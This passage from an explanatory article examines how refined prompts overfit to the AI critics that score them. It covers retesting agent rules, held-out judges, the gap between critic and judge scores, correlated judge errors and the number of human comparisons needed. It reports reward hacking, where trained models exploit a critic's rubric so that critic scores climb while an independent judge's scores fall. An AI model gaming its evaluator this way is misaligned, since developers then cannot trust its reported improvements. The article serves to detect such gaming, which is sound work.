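Text is bloat if removing it would leave the behaviour no worse, and a length limit can't show which text that is. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) records six weeks of one personal repository, where the rules for coding agents grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A cap on the main file shortened that file, but rules moved into others. A manual edit then cut the total by 32%, but three weeks later it had grown back by 27%.

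Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also repeated five tasks on which agents had previously failed, with and without the fix for each failure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of them, and in three the old failure didn't return even without the fix. This is weak evidence that the fixes were obsolete, because each condition had only three runs and only one of the three cases involved removing a written rule. But all thirty sessions took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and setting a date to retest it.

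A test like this requires a record of the original failure, which Chakrabarti's comments provide. The test works less well for safety rules, which often guard against rare failures. If an agent without the rule would cause harm once in 100 tasks, three trial runs would miss the problem 97% of the time. Chakrabarti advises developers to keep a person involved in deletions and to exempt safety instructions from automatic pruning.

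## Checking a refined prompt with outside judges and people

Retesting a single rule is fairly simple, because the old failure either returns or doesn't. Telling whether a whole refined prompt has improved is harder, because its score comes from the critic whose preferences it may now reflect. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* reports an unusually wide range of checks on one refined prompt, each ruling out a different explanation for the higher score.

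### Checks on the deep-research agent

The agent has an orchestrator, which plans the work and assembles a report, and a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of documents. GEPA refined both prompts. A report gets no reward if its answer is wrong. Otherwise, its reward depends on whether the cited pages exist (25%), are relevant (30%) and support the specific claim (30%), and whether the citation numbers are correct (15%). Two small OpenAI models judged relevance and support. The agent and the optimizer also ran on OpenAI models, so a bias shared by that company's models could have affected every part of the loop.

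The researchers kept all questions about the same article in one set, so the 500 test tasks shared no topics with the refinement tasks. This mattered because nearly half of the refined prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. Such a list is no use on new topics, so the gain of 0.079 on the test tasks must have come from something else, most likely a few general rules such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it.

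The list of memorized answers didn't seem to help much even on the questions it covered. The refined prompt gained 0.090 on the 24 training questions, compared with 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks that GEPA used to choose it. The study concludes that the memorized answers earned no reward. That is probably right, but the test is weak. The starting prompt already got 22 of the 24 answers right, so the list could have corrected two at most. The change in reward also varied between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the main test. With that much variation, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.13.

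Three runs with different random seeds tested whether the improvement was one lucky search.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 tasks with new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three test gains were statistically significant, so luck in a single search can't explain them. The run with the smallest validation gain had the second-largest gain on new topics, so a developer who compared only validation scores would have ranked the runs wrongly.

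The researchers also deleted the memorized answers from the refined prompt and tested what was left on 100 tasks. The starting prompt scored 0.684, the stripped prompt 0.731 and the full refined prompt 0.767, so the stripped prompt kept 57% of the gain. However, the stripped prompt didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the deleted text may have contributed anywhere from none to most of the gain. The researchers call the stripped prompt hand-written, but GEPA wrote its rules and a person only removed text, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of the same rules.

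These checks all used the same judges as the refinement, so they can't rule out critic overfitting. The study therefore added a human check and a judge from another company. One author labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the published comparison covers 45 of them. The OpenAI model that judged support agreed with the author on 36 and was too lenient in seven of its nine errors. The OpenAI model that judged relevance agreed on 35 and was too strict in all ten of its errors. Claude Opus 4.8, from Anthropic, agreed with the author on 36 for support and 41 for relevance.

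These labels suggest that the judges are reasonably accurate, but they don't show that the gain is real. By the author's standard, the support judge wrongly accepted seven citations and wrongly rejected two, so it overstated support by about 11 percentage points. If it overstated support equally for both prompts, the error cancels out when the two are compared. But the measured gain in support was only 9.5 points, so the whole gain could have come from the judge overstating support more for the refined prompt's reports. Checking this would require comparing the judge's errors on labeled citations from each prompt, but the study gives only one agreement rate for all the citations together.

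Opus 4.8 then rescored the reports for 12 of the test tasks. The refined prompt gained 0.129 on Opus's scores and 0.069 on the OpenAI judges' scores. This is encouraging, because the gain should have been smaller under Opus if the prompt had mainly been fitted to the OpenAI judges' preferences. This is the most relevant check in the study, but 12 tasks are far too few. If rewards varied as much as on the main test, each gain has a margin of error of about 0.2. Rescoring all 500 tasks would have given a much clearer answer.

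### Two comparisons that changed the judge

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tested whether the choice of critic affects how well a prompt does under another judge. Their prompt for moral dilemmas tells a model to name the people affected, project the consequences, state what is uncertain and only then decide. They refined it with textual gradients in two runs, both with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target model. The critic was Haiku itself in one run and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in the other. The loop penalised answers that named fewer than four affected parties or fewer than two uncertainties.

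Cooper and Velásquez then tried both refined prompts on four target models and had Haiku and Grok each count the affected parties in every answer. The table shows the average counts.

| Target model | Refined with Haiku: Haiku's count | Refined with Haiku: Grok's count | Refined with Grok: Haiku's count | Refined with Grok: Grok's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.24 | 6.21 | 6.90 | 6.95 |
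| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.22 | 5.42 | 6.57 | 6.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.61 | 6.04 | 7.82 | 8.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.92 | 6.41 | 7.15 | 6.64 |

When Haiku had been the critic, it counted 0.80 more parties than Grok did in Haiku's answers and 0.57 more in Grok's answers. When Grok had been the critic, Haiku counted only 0.46 more than Grok in Haiku's answers and 0.21 fewer in Grok's. Cooper and Velásquez conclude that the critic should come from a different company than the target model.

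The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because Grok was the outside judge for the first prompt but the critic for the second, a limitation that Cooper and Velásquez acknowledge. A prompt adapted to Grok's way of counting would raise Grok's counts and shrink the difference in the same way.

Comparing the two prompts under the same judge is more informative. Averaged over the four models, answers written with the Grok-refined prompt named 0.91 more affected parties than answers written with the Haiku-refined prompt when Grok counted, and 0.61 more when Haiku counted. The Grok-refined prompt therefore did better even under Haiku, as often happened with the lenient critic's prompts for Swiss law, but its lead was about a third smaller. Much of the lead may also come from the wording, since the Grok-refined prompt asks for at least six affected parties and the other for five. There was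 only one run with each critic, and nobody checked whether people preferred answers that named more parties.

In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Llama 3.3 was both the critic and the final judge, so the researchers had four other models re-score saved outputs from ten of the optimizer's prompts and ten from a rival method, SPO. The outputs stayed the same, so any change in the scores had to come from the judges. On a scale from 1 to 5, the optimizer's lead over SPO was 0.18 under Llama and between 0.09 and 0.20 under the other four.

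The advantage remained after re-scoring, but the other method also chooses prompts by an AI judge's comparisons. If both methods had overfit to the same AI preferences, the effect would mostly cancel out. The re-scoring is therefore good evidence that one method beats the other, but not that either improved on its starting prompts. Ten student volunteers also compared the two methods' answers to 20 questions without knowing which was which, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama. Llama had scored the two answers differently on all 20 questions, so the test couldn't reveal differences that people would notice but Llama's scores would not reflect.

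### The gap between critic and held-out judge

These studies compare judges once, at the end. Following the difference throughout refinement shows when a prompt starts to overfit. The *critic-to-judge gap* is the critic's average score for a set of outputs minus the held-out judge's average score for the same outputs, on the same scale. If C₀ and H₀ are the two averages for the starting prompt and Cₜ and Hₜ are the averages after round t, then

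gap after round t = Cₜ − Hₜ

growth in the gap = (Cₜ − C₀) − (Hₜ − H₀)

The growth in the gap between the critic's and the held-out judge's scores is the critic's gain minus the held-out judge's gain, so a constant difference in leniency cancels out. In *Narration-of-Thought*, for example, Haiku counted 0.51 more parties than Grok in Sonnet's answers with either prompt. But if the gap grows from 1 to 3, two points of the critic's gain don't appear in the held-out judge's scores.

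This measure comes mainly from research on training model weights with written rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the critic. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much, so it was too expensive to use at every step but affordable for periodic checks. Both scores rose at first, but Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the critic's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. Simple leniency by the critic could explain the initial gap but not its growth.

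The gap between the critic's score and the held-out judge's can grow without overfitting. A real improvement might add two points on the critic's scale and only one on the held-out judge's. But a difference in scale can't make one score fall as the other rises, so a held-out score that stalls or falls is a stronger warning than the gap alone. Yang and colleagues also point out that the held-out judge's errors could change as the outputs change.

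Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a more specific measure. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the critic had just begun to mark as satisfied and calculated the share of these judgments that three models from different companies all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger critic, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The same calculation would work for prompts and would show a developer which criteria were being exploited.

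The panel used the critic's rubric, so it could reveal mistakes in applying the rubric but not flaws in the rubric itself. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. A held-out judge should therefore also assess the outputs without the critic's rubric.

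### When the judges make the same mistakes

Different models can also share a bias that no rubric put there. In the selection example from the first section, the winning prompt was really 1.90 points better than the average candidate. The critic still overrated it by another 1.90 on new messages. Suppose a held-out judge's bias varies as much as the critic's and has a correlation of ρ with it. On average, this judge would put the prompt's advantage at

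1.90 + ρ × 1.90

and the gap would be (1 − ρ) × 1.90.

| Correlation between the biases | Critic's estimate | Held-out judge's estimate | Gap | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 3.80 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 0.6 | 3.80 | 3.04 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0 | 1.90 |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the gap is only half of the critic's bias. A developer who knew the correlation could estimate the full bias by dividing the gap by 1 − ρ, which gives 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.90, and then subtract it from the critic's estimate. Adding more judges with the same correlation wouldn't help, because each would overrate the prompt by 0.95 on average, and so would the panel.

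A correlation of around 0.5 between judges' errors is realistic for current models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers for which the better one was known. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average on a general benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 there and 0.60 on a set of safety questions. Choosing a judge from another company made little difference. Among six leading models, the average correlation on the general benchmark was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models.

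Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For three judges with a correlation of 0.56, this is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the same formula for nine judges from seven model families. The judges labelled how pairs of sentences relate, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

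A judge from a different model family is still better than another copy of the same judge. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels of only Qwen3 judges had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Even a different kind of system may not make independent errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

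These studies measured errors on individual items, while the calculation for the shop uses bias towards whole prompts. Two judges can get the same difficult question wrong without favoring the same style of answer, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for prompt refinement but hasn't been measured there.

Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one may make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 for such pairs. But the small models were right 66% of the time, which makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose people would prefer the new prompt's replies 55% of the time. A judge with 66% accuracy and no bias towards either prompt would pick them 0.55 × 0.66 + 0.45 × 0.34 = 51.6% of the time, compared with 54.2% for a judge with 92% accuracy. The weaker judge would need about seven times as many comparisons to detect the difference,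 which may be affordable with a small model. It might also be misled in the same ways as the critic. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak critic made about seven times as many errors of this kind as their strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

### How many comparisons people need to make

Human judgement is the best protection against a bias that all the models share, but it is expensive, so it matters which comparisons people make. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which looks acceptable. But choosing the answer it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. GPT-5 mostly agreed with the reference about which questions had good answers overall, but among answers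 to the same question, the correlation was only 0.27.

The same thing could happen if the shop checked its judge on unrelated replies. Its staff should instead compare the old and new prompts' replies to the same message, unlabeled and in random order, and choose the better one. They can then check how often the AI judge agrees with them.

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) ran a human comparison of about the size many developers could afford. In 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties, people preferred answers written with an extra rubric for being proactive. The 95% confidence interval was 74% to 86%, which is precise enough to establish a preference that large. If people had preferred the new answers only 55% of the time, the interval would have been about 47% to 63%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

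For the shop, a 5-point difference can mean that people prefer the new prompt's replies 55% of the time instead of 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 comparisons

| Share of comparisons the new prompt really wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | about 780 |
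| 52.5% | about 3,100 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The last row applies if "5 points" means a lead of 52.5% to 47.5%. These figures leave out ties and assume that every comparison uses a different message. Having ten people judge the same pair tells the shop more about that pair, but it doesn't replace comparisons on ten different messages.

At a minute each, 780 comparisons take 13 hours, which is reasonable for a major change but not for every round. Combining a few human labels with many AI verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can save more than half of them when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. A sample of 50 comparisons can't confirm a small improvement, but it is still useful for catching a prompt that people clearly dislike.

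### A protocol for the online shop

The shop could combine these checks in the following way.

1. Before refinement starts, divide the customer messages into three sets by topic, for feedback, for choosing between prompts and for the final test. Save the starting prompt's replies to all three.
2. Choose a held-out judge from a different model family than the critic. Give it the shop's original goal in plain language instead of the critic's rubric, and check it against about 50 blind human comparisons.
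3. Every few rounds, have the critic and the held-out judge score the same replies from the second set, and record both scores and the gap.
4. Stop when the critic's score has risen over three checks in a row but the held-out judge's hasn't. Go back to the prompt that the held-out judge scored highest.
5. Use the third set to compare that prompt with the starting prompt, with people as the judges and, if possible, an AI model that had no part in the earlier steps.
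6. Repeat the whole process with at least two other random seeds before concluding that the method works.

The number of checks in the stopping rule is a judgement call, because small dips are often chance. If the shop's scores varied as much as those of the deep-research agent, a comparison of two prompts on 100 messages would have a standard error of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single fall of 0.02 could easily be chance. The final set could also include frozen and impossible test cases like those in PROCTOR, which catch other faults.

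Step 5 needs new judges because the held-out judge has already helped to choose the prompt. In the selection example, suppose the shop picks the best of its eight candidates by the average score of two judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.5. The averaged bias has a variance of 3 instead of 4, so the total variance is 8 and the choice improves slightly, with the winner's true advantage rising from 1.90 to about 2.01. But on new messages, each judge's scores would show an advantage of about 3.52. The gap between the judges would be zero on average, so comparing them would not reveal that both were about 1.5 points too high.

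A judge that has helped with selection or stopping can still serve as a critic in later runs, but the shop then needs a new held-out judge. Rotating the criteria may also help. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model couldn't rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria left out each time, the held-out judge's average score late in training was 7 points higher on science questions and 2 points higher on medical ones. Nobody seems to have tried this with prompts yet, but it would be easy to add to a refinement loop.
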